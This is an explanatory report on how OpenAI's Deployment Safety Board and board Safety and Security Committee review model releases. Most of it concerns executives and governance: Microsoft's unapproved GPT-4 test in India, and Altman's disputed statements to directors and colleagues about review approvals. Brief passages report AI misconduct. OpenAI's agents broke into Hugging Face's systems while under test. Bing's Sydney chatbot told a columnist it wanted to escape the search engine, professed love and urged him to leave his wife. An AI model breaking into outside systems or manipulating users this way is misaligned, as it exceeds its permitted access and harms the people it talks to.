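# The authority of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and its board's Safety and Security Committee

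## The two review bodies and the company around them

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had two bodies that check its AI models before release. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's lead investor, whose task is to review new models for major risks. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to OpenAI's board of directors, which created it in May 2024. OpenAI's management also has a staff group, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews risk assessments and recommends how to respond.

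A review body can have the right to stop a release and still have no effect on releases. The company may go ahead without asking, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, or the reviewers may see every model and approve them all. Conversely, a group with no right to decide will shape every release if the people who do decide always follow its advice.

Formal authority is the right to decide, as set out in a charter, policy or contract. Real authority is effective control over what the company does, regardless of who holds that right. Reading the charter is enough to identify who has formal authority, but identifying who has real authority requires looking at cases, preferably ones where the reviewers disagreed with the people who wanted to release a model.

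### The Deployment Safety Board

Most of what OpenAI and Microsoft have published about the DSB's procedure dates from October 2023. Before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked several leading AI companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, and it published the request with *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One area was "responsible capability scaling", meaning how a company manages risk as its models grow more capable. Microsoft (2023) described the DSB under that heading in its response. It wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulator asked for a safety review, because they expected to need a thorough one before release.

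The procedure starts with capability thresholds, which Microsoft and OpenAI define together. A model that crosses one must be reviewed before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means use in a product built on the model. Teams from the companies then prepare written files, which Microsoft calls artefacts, for the board. These record how the teams identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing (people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. The review also covers "model capability discovery", Microsoft's term for finding out what the model can do.

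Microsoft then runs its own safety review of the finished product, where it can add further safeguards and measure whether they work. Its product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases to its experts in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A product could pass Microsoft's review without ever having gone to the DSB, so Microsoft's internal clearance does not mean the DSB has approved it.

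The Deployment Safety Board that witnesses called "OpenAI's" at the 2026 trial of a lawsuit over OpenAI's mission was almost certainly the board it shared with Microsoft, not a separate in-house committee. In its statement for the British summit, OpenAI (2023) described "a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft" and mentioned no second board of that name. Both companies gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through the joint board. The witnesses probably called it OpenAI's because they knew it from OpenAI's side.

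The two companies described their joint board slightly differently. Microsoft wrote of a process for reviewing models, while OpenAI wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". OpenAI's claim is stronger because a review can end in nonbinding advice, while a body that approves decisions can also refuse them. Under OpenAI's wording, both companies need the board's consent to deploy a powerful OpenAI model. OpenAI also wrote, though Microsoft did not, that the DSB deals with deployment and has no say in whether to train a model of a given size or capability.

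Microsoft also said that the companies had used the process on "several frontier models, including GPT-4", whereas OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". They can both be right if the other models came between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the two statements that October, or if Microsoft was counting reviews of models that fell below the threshold. If OpenAI's version is accurate, the board had processes from 2021 but no model required its approval until GPT-4, so the disputes over GPT-4 concern the first time anyone had to follow the rules.

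When Microsoft and OpenAI described the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), neither said who sits on it, what the thresholds are, or what happens when the two companies disagree. Both expected the arrangement to change. It is unclear whether the DSB still meets.

### The committee and the advisory group

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024. It was led by four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who is also OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security, and the retired US general Paul Nakasone joined in June. The committee's initial role was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganized the committee without Altman and made the computer scientist Zico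 Kolter its chair. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release.

The SAG predates the committee. It originates in the Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on severe risks, which OpenAI (2023) first published on 18 December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score a model's risks in several categories as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, and could deploy it only at medium or below. An advisory group would review the safety reports and send them to executives and the board. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that the executives would decide and the board could reverse their decisions. The second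 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG's formal role is only advisory, since leadership "can approve or reject" the safeguards it recommends. The SSC oversees those decisions.

The September 2024 preview launch of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, shows how the three bodies differ. The SAG, a staff group advising management, dealt with the model's risk level and the safeguards to match. OpenAI (2025) later described the group's work as evaluating "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies" for leadership. The SSC, acting on behalf of the directors, reviewed the criteria by which OpenAI had judged o1 fit for launch and the results of the safety evaluations. The DSB's role would have covered both companies. Under the 2023 rules, neither could deploy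 o1 without the DSB's approval if the model crossed a threshold. OpenAI's September post on o1 and the SSC does not mention the DSB, so it does not show whether the DSB reviewed the model.

In the same post, OpenAI described the committee's review of o1 in the past tense and the rebuilt committee in the future tense. The group that reviewed o1 was therefore presumably still the one from May, which included the chief executive.

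OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the company's decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed with" the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" allows for decisions that go to neither body.

### The company

OpenAI is unusual in that a nonprofit's board controls the for-profit company that builds and sells its models. TIME reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft also supplies the supercomputers on which OpenAI develops its models, sells access to the models through its Azure cloud service, and builds them into its own products, such as the chatbot in its search engine Bing. It can therefore release an OpenAI model to the public without OpenAI launching anything. A review that bound only OpenAI would have missed these releases, which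 is the best explanation for a joint board. The joint board also gave a seat in the review to a company with a large commercial interest in the outcome.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts that employees and Microsoft pressed for his return and he came back. The directors had the formal authority to remove the chief executive but lacked the practical power to keep him out. OpenAI formed the SSC six months later.

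When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can issue ordinary shares while committing itself to a public purpose. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Microsoft took a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion at the time, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, while the people who train and sell the models work for OpenAI Group.

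Some of the evidence about how review worked in practice comes from trial testimony. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 with several current and former OpenAI insiders as witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The local news site Piedmont Exedra covered the day the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, and from a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against Musk and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The dismissal does not establish whether any particular model skipped its review, so the testimony still has to be assessed on its own merits.

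The SSC and the SAG have come under more scrutiny since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

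That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that in their view "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI": the SSC, the SAG and a Mission Advisory Council. The omission of the DSB is weak evidence that the joint board had become less prominent, because a letter about dismissals at OpenAI would be unlikely to go to a body shared with Microsoft. In November California sued OpenAI over its safety record, and the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

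### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI establish the DSB's processes | Microsoft |
| 2022 | Microsoft reportedly tests GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval | press report of 2024 |
| February 2023 | Bing's new chatbot urges a newspaper columnist to leave his wife | TIME |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | public record |
| October 2023 | Both companies describe the DSB in statements for the British summit | Microsoft; OpenAI |
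| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who then returns | GZERO Media |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| 28 May 2024 | OpenAI's board forms the SSC | OpenAI |
| 16 September 2024 | OpenAI announces the rebuilt SSC | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the second version of the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI restructures into the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Nolan |
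| April 2026 | The trial of Musk's lawsuit begins | Axios |
| May 2026 | The judge dismisses Musk's claims | KTVU |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | ITPro |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports the end of the preparedness team; OpenAI disputes it | Constantin |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins the nonprofit's board and the SSC | Christiano |
| Autumn 2026 | Three dismissed safety researchers write to the SSC and the SAG | Korbak and colleagues |
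| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | ITPro |
| November 2026 | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | ITPro |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it is holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |

A review body's authority can fail in any of its six parts: what must come to it for review, who may waive the review, who sits on the body, what it may decide, what information it receives and from whom, and whether it has ever stopped anything.

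## What had to come to review: the test of GPT-4 in India

When Microsoft and OpenAI described the DSB's reviews in October 2023, neither mentioned any way for the board to find out on its own that a model had crossed the threshold. The board relied on review requests from the people who wanted to deploy a model. In late 2022, Microsoft apparently let Bing users in India talk to an early version of GPT-4 without requesting a review.

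### From the Indian test to the public launch

In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Tests of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, began before the companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021. If Microsoft later used GPT-4 in India, it may have swapped the new model into the existing trial, and the staff in charge may have seen this as an update to an old test.

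The first public sign of trouble came on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a user complained on Microsoft's support site about "rude" responses from a chatbot called "Sidney". Digital Trends reported on the post in February 2023 and placed the tests in India and Indonesia, sometime between November and January. Other testers had made similar complaints on the same forum by late November, according to Futurism's *Beta Busted*. Fortune (2023) described a hostile exchange between an Indian user and the chatbot from the same period.

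According to Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, the DSB also found out about the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely. He didn't say when, but it must have been before Microsoft opened the chatbot to a wider public in February 2023, because he complained that the DSB knew about the test and let the rollout go ahead.

Microsoft at first gave only a limited group access to the new Bing. Within weeks, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months* pointed out that similar problems were already evident in November.

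That delay is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own case for releasing products in stages. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it had released Bing Chat incrementally so that it could deal with problems before more people had access. It listed the cap on conversation length among its safeguards and described rounds of adversarial testing before the limited preview, but it left the Indian test out of its description of the launch. If someone had given the DSB the Indian complaints before February, it could have asked for a cap before the launch. This assumes that the November and February chatbots had the same fault, which the descriptions make likely but nobody has shown.

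OpenAI's directors were a separate group from the DSB. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI, Altman, the chief executive, failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The summary lists the episode among the reasons they came to distrust him, so they must have learned of it some other way, presumably before they dismissed him in November 2023. The summary does not identify who told them, and it is unclear whether they knew before the February launch, when they could still have objected to it.

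### The evidence for the bypass

Kokotajlo's account became public in June 2024 in a New York Times article by Roose that the NZ Herald reprinted. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Someone had told him that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first, and that the DSB did nothing to stop the wider rollout once it found out.

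All of this is hearsay. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the time, but he did not claim to have attended the DSB's discussions or seen its files, and he did not name his source. Even the claim about the model was something that "some" of his colleagues believed. He also had a cause to promote, as he was helping to organise an open letter calling for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. But he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, and said he was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. That makes it unlikely that he invented the story, but his source may still have been wrong.

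Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disagreed with him in the same article, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, defended the company's safety record in general terms, but the article included no comment from her on India.

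Microsoft's denial at first made Kokotajlo's story look weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the test his "sole specific complaint" in the article and noted the denial. But on 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that Microsoft had initially denied the test "before reversing course" (U.S. Senate, 2024). They wrote that Microsoft had admitted that it tested an "early version" of GPT-4 in India before the safety review had cleared it.

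Microsoft's reversal is the best evidence that the bypass happened, because a company has little reason to admit something so awkward if it is untrue. But the reversal is poorly documented. Warren and Trahan's letter cites only the New York Times article of 4 June 2024 for it, and the NZ Herald's copy of that article includes Shaw's denial but no retraction. The New York Times probably added Microsoft's new position to a later version. The letter does not quote Microsoft, so it is not clear how much the company conceded. It might have admitted that the model was GPT-4 without accepting that anyone had broken a rule.

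Microsoft's statements from February 2023 do not settle which model it was using either. A spokesperson told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models" that Microsoft had begun testing more than a year before. This describes how the tests began but leaves open which model Indian users were talking to in November 2022. It is compatible with the later admission, though most readers would have concluded from it that the test had nothing to do with GPT-4. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, reportedly called Sydney an early prototype of the new Bing. This is weak evidence because the quotation comes from a reader's comment under a post by the AI writer Gary Marcus, and a prototype could have run on a different model.

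The user complaints show that members of the public were using a badly behaved Microsoft chatbot in November 2022, but they too leave open whether it ran on GPT-4. It is also unknown whether these complaints were the reports that reached the DSB.

Hagey's account comes from a different part of the company. The insiders she relied on may have known directly what Altman did or did not tell the directors, even if they knew about the test only second-hand. That makes her account useful support for Kokotajlo's, although some of the people best placed to talk about the boardroom had voted to dismiss Altman and had an interest in justifying that vote. Mira Murati's sworn testimony about a false claim of legal clearance, reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), concerns a different episode and does not corroborate any of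 this.

| Account | Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum user, November 2022 (Digital Trends) | "Sidney" gave rude replies | First-hand | Undisputed, but does not identify the model |
| Microsoft, February 2023 (Semafor) | Tests in India began in late 2020 on "earlier models" | Company statement | Undisputed, but leaves late 2022 open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 (NZ Herald) | Microsoft did not get approval for the test | Hearsay | Microsoft denied it, then reportedly admitted it |
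| Kokotajlo, June 2024 (NZ Herald) | The DSB found out and did nothing to stop the rollout | Hearsay | Neither confirmed nor specifically denied |
| Shaw, June 2024 (NZ Herald) | The tests used no OpenAI model | Company statement | Reportedly withdrawn |
| Shaw, June 2024 (NZ Herald) | A predecessor board approved the 2023 release | Company statement | Hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 account |
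| Warren and Trahan, August 2024 (U.S. Senate) | Microsoft admitted using GPT-4 in India before approval | Second-hand report of an admission | Original wording not quoted |
| Hagey, 2025 (*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*) | Altman did not tell the directors | Insider accounts | Unsworn |

### The "predecessor" board

Shaw's remark about a predecessor does not fit what his company, Microsoft, had written eight months earlier, when it dated the joint board's processes to 2021. If the DSB had been working since 2021, it is odd that an earlier body was approving a GPT-4 product in 2023.

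The companies most likely set up the procedure before they set up the board. Microsoft's 2021 date is for the DSB's "processes", and a less formal group could have run those until the companies gave it a name and fixed members, perhaps during 2023. Both statements would then be true. Shaw may also have been wrong, as he apparently was about the model. Or the companies may have replaced the original group because of what happened in India. That would be a consequence of the bypass, but neither company has said this happened.

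Shaw said that the DSB's predecessor approved the release in early 2023, but he did not claim that it had approved anything in India. If the test went ahead before a required approval, it makes little difference whether the approving body was the DSB or its predecessor. Defending Microsoft on the grounds that nobody could have bypassed the DSB in 2022, because it did not yet exist, would therefore rest on a technicality.

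A better defence is that nobody outside the companies knows what the rules were in November 2022. The published description of what triggers a review dates from October 2023, almost a year after the test, and the companies may have tightened the rules in between. The test would have needed review under the 2023 description, as the next few paragraphs argue. It probably needed review in 2022 too, since both Kokotajlo's source and Hagey's insiders treated the missing approval as a failure, which people inside OpenAI would have been less likely to do if no rule had required it.

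### Whether a live test counts as deployment

The 2023 description required a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft could argue that a trial in one or two countries is neither. Search engine companies constantly test changes on a fraction of their users, and few engineers would call each trial a release. Trials also produce information that reviewers need, because ordinary users do things that testers do not think of. If the DSB had to approve every trial, it would either slow product teams down or start approving trials without looking at them.

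Microsoft's handling of the new Bing undermines the argument. When the product launched in February 2023, it too was open only to a limited set of users, as Fortune reported at the time. Yet Shaw called this a release and said a board had reviewed it. Microsoft therefore accepted that a product could need review before most people had access to it. The main difference in India was that Microsoft had not announced anything, which did nothing to protect the people using the model.

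OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as the "first eligible deployment" is awkward whether it means the Indian test or the launches of 2023. If it means the test, the first deployment covered by the rules went ahead without approval. If it means the launches, OpenAI did not count the test as a deployment, and either company could have let the public use a powerful model for months before a review was required.

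Outsiders also cannot check whether the version of GPT-4 tested in India crossed the threshold, which is unpublished. Warren and Trahan called it an "early version," so it might have been less capable than the model OpenAI released in March 2023, and it might have had less safety training.

A clearer rule would require review by the time anyone outside the two companies can use a model. The companies could still exempt small trials if they limited the number of users and told the DSB in advance. In their U.S. Senate letter, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI what circumstances, if any, would allow a product to bypass review, and what the DSB's threshold was.

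### Who had to ask, and who could refuse

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the DSB approves decisions "by either party" to deploy. Under that wording, the company that decides to deploy should request approval. In India, that company was Microsoft. OpenAI had built the model, but Microsoft ran Bing and knew which users were getting which version. OpenAI's staff seem to have known much less. If Kokotajlo is right, some of them believed, but did not know, that GPT-4 was in the product, and the DSB found out because users complained.

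Any review that depends on submissions has a serious weakness, because the company with the most to gain from skipping the review is also the one that knows whether it is due. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by requiring Microsoft to report every use of new models outside Microsoft as a condition of access. Their contract may have included this condition, but neither company has said so.

It is less certain whether the DSB could have stopped Microsoft. OpenAI's wording implies that it could, while Microsoft described only a review. One later report suggests that OpenAI had limited influence over the launch. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had gone ahead.

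OpenAI's warning does not show that the DSB refused the launch, and Shaw said that the predecessor board approved it. OpenAI's representatives could have voiced their concerns and then voted yes, or the warnings could have come from people with no role in the review. But if OpenAI had a veto and thought that the launch was too risky, it is strange that it gave a warning instead of using it. Either OpenAI did not think the risks were serious enough to block the launch, or it did not believe that it could. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money, so a veto would have been hard to use even if OpenAI formally had one.

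The split between the companies also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Warren and Trahan sent their questions about the Indian test to Altman, although Microsoft had run it. They asked him for a list of every case in which OpenAI's products had bypassed safety protocols, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. Altman could have answered for OpenAI's own launches, but he would have needed Microsoft's records to answer for a test inside Bing.

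No report describes a penalty for the bypass. Nobody is known to have suspended the test, restricted Microsoft's access to the model or ordered a review of how the test had gone ahead. Microsoft itself imposed the cap on conversations, but only after the chatbot's behaviour had become front-page news.

### A minor lapse or a precedent

There is a fairly strong case that the episode was minor. A chatbot gave rude replies to some people in India and Indonesia. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public a few months later, and nobody has linked the test to any serious harm. The companies were also following a new procedure, and by OpenAI's count GPT-4 was the first model to need it. People often get a procedure wrong the first time, and a product team at Microsoft may not have known that the DSB existed.

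But this judgement relies on hindsight. Part of the DSB's task was to find out what a new model could do, and until someone had done that work, nobody could be sure the test was low-risk. If Microsoft had good reasons to expect no serious harm, it could have presented them to the DSB and probably got approval quickly.

The opposing view is that low-stakes cases matter because they set the precedent for high-stakes ones. Submitting GPT-4 for review before a small trial would have done Microsoft little harm, since it had no public launch date to miss. A company that skips the review when waiting would do little harm gives outsiders little reason to expect it to comply when a competitor is about to release a better product. Within the company, if one team skips the review without consequences, the next team has less reason to wait for approval.

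This argument is stronger if commercial pressure was growing, and there is sworn evidence that it was. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified in May 2026 that during her years at the company it became less focused on research and more on commercial products, as Piedmont Exedra reported. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was talking about GPT-4 Turbo and assuming facts that Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, hoped to prove. His principle still applies to the test in India, because a safe outcome does not show that the people who skipped the review had reason to expect one.

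The precedent argument has a weak point, because people can be casual about small risks and careful about large ones, and many sensible organisations work this way on purpose. If someone with the authority to do so looked at the test and decided that it did not need review, the precedent is that officials may use their judgement, which is fairly harmless. If nobody asked, the precedent is that product teams may decide for themselves. Kokotajlo's account suggests that nobody asked, but his knowledge of that decision is second-hand.

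On balance, the precedent view is more convincing. It does not depend on GPT-4 having been dangerous, and the minor-lapse view would be much easier to accept if either company had shown that it corrected the lapse.

### The bypass and the response to it

The test in India shows that Microsoft had the technical means to put a new OpenAI model in front of the public before the DSB had approved it, and that no safeguard prevented this. A single case does not show how often this happened, and a rate cannot be calculated because nobody has published how many products should have gone to the DSB. The intent is also unclear, since a mistake, an ambiguous rule and a deliberate decision to avoid the DSB would all have produced the same test.

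The bypass alone is weak evidence about the DSB's authority, because even a powerful review body will sometimes miss something, especially when it is new and depends on others to report to it. The DSB's response is more informative. Once a powerful body learned of a bypass, it would normally act, for example by suspending the test until it had finished its review. A body without real authority would probably let the matter go, so inaction would be strong evidence that the DSB lacked such authority.

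Microsoft reportedly admitted the bypass, but the more important claim, that the DSB did nothing, rests on what someone told Kokotajlo. His claim is also compatible with Shaw's. The DSB, or its predecessor, may have learned of the test, reviewed the model, seen no reason to stop Microsoft and approved the February launch. That would be a much better record than ignoring the problem, but the unapproved test would still have had no known consequence.

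In June 2024, about a year and a half after the test, Shaw denied on Microsoft's behalf that the company had used any OpenAI model in India. If he believed this, whoever briefed him either had no record of the bypass or did not check it. A proper investigation should have left such a record. If he did not believe it, the denial was dishonest, which is worse.

Altman's silence towards the directors matters more for the question of authority. The directors could have dismissed him or demanded that OpenAI enforce the DSB's rules, but they could not act on a bypass they did not know about. Hagey's account does not establish when Altman found out, so he may not have been hiding it from the start. Even so, the directors had to learn from someone else that Microsoft had skipped a safety review, at a time when they were also relying on Altman to tell them which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved.

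## Who could waive a review or report it as passed

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, has since testified that Altman wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had excused a new model from DSB review.

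The test in India apparently went ahead because nobody asked the DSB. In these two cases, if the accounts are right, the problem was what Altman told colleagues about the DSB's decisions and rules. Such statements can let a company bypass its reviewers without anyone openly defying them.

### Three enhancements, one approval

The DSB may have refused the other two enhancements or not yet reviewed them, and neither company is known to have released them without approval. The story is therefore evidence of a false report to the directors, but not of a second bypass.

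Altman may have believed what he said. Someone could have told him that all three features had cleared review when the DSB had only received the files, or he could have expected the last two approvals within days and spoken too soon. Toner's discovery shows that the statement was wrong, but not what he knew when he made it. Either way, directors who believed him had no reason to ask about the two features that the DSB had not approved.

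Toner is a partisan witness, since she voted to dismiss Altman. In 2024 she told a podcast that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright, Fortune (2024) reported. In sworn testimony in May 2026, she similarly said that she was used to the board not being informed about things, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal.

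Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the board from 2018 to 2023. In a video deposition shown to the jury on 7 May 2026, she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She cited resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior managers had raised. She believed the nonprofit's structure worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed. MEXC quoted a former director, apparently McCauley, as having no "high degree of confidence at all" that the information reaching the board allowed informed decisions.

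McCauley's reported testimony is about Altman's reliability in general, so it supports Hagey's account of a distrustful board but doesn't confirm the count of approvals. McCauley and Toner also lost their seats when Altman returned, as Fortune (2026) noted, which gave both a reason to defend the dismissal. But the count is unusually easy to check, because the DSB's files should show which of the three features it had approved and when. OpenAI could have published that without revealing anything sensitive about the models.

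### Murati and the legal department

In a deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that she had gone to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". She said she then made sure that the model went through the DSB, to be safe.

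Murati knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she may not have known what Kwon had told Altman. Kwon could have said that the model needed review, that he had not decided, or something qualified that Altman shortened to "no review needed". Murati called the difference between the two men "misalignment", a mild word that would fit any of these possibilities. Her flat "no" in answer to the lawyer fits the first two better.

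Neither Peters nor Harrison Dupré, who also covered the deposition, named the model. The evidence that it was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, comes from elsewhere in the case. In October 2025 Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, called the episode "the Turbo matter" while questioning Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who, as a director, had supported dismissing Altman.

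Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He testified that the screenshots in that section had all come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter, so the memo isn't a second source for the episode. When Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said he didn't know. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but had since realised that he had only heard about it second-hand.

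So the case rests mainly on Murati, who now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. That is a reason for caution, but she doesn't seem out to ruin Altman. She told the court that her criticism was "completely management related". She had wanted him to stay as chief executive in November 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also volunteered that the model had gone to the DSB, which makes the story less damaging to him.

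Murati's wider complaint was that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. The Turbo episode closely fits that description, but it does little to corroborate her complaint because she is the source for both.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review

The day after the jury saw Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The second claim agrees with Murati's account, but the first contradicts it.

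Murati's account deserves more weight because she was describing her own actions under oath, while Molo was setting out what he hoped to prove. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, KTVU reported.

Both could be partly right. The DSB might have finished its review only after OpenAI had given developers access to the model, in which case the model went through the DSB but was unreviewed when OpenAI released it. Molo might also have meant a different safety review. The date of the DSB's decision would show whether the first explanation is correct, but neither company has made it public.

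David Schizer, the former law dean whom Musk's side had hired, took no position on which version was true. He assumed Molo's version when he gave his opinion that a board cannot accept such a release, so that opinion does not apply if Murati is right.

Part of Schizer's reasoning still holds, though. AIChief quoted him as saying that "what matters is the process issue", meaning that a product that needs a safety review has to get one. On that view, a chief executive who wrongly says a model is exempt has done something serious even if a colleague then sends it for review. OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson attacked Schizer's expertise, saying he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to, and he seems to be right if the question is what directors should accept from a chief executive.

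### Altman's replies and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", KTVU reported. He accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down. When Molo cited Sutskever's charge of a pattern of lying, Altman disputed how Molo had characterised it and asked to see the testimony. He also said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios. In these replies, he did not address what he had told Murati about the lawyers or the directors about the three enhancements.

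Two of OpenAI's directors had already answered some of the criticism in 2024. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, wrote in the Economist about an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. It had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reported. Investigators could have reached that conclusion even if they believed Altman had misreported the DSB's approvals.

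OpenAI's main answer to the lawsuit was that Musk wanted to undermine a leading competitor of his own company, xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. This is a good reason to be wary of his lawyers' account, but it has much less bearing on Murati, who had no known stake in Musk's success.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. A claim brought after the limitation period, here two to three years, fails whether or not the facts behind it are true. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled what Altman told Murati, because Musk's claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

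### How waivers can empty a review

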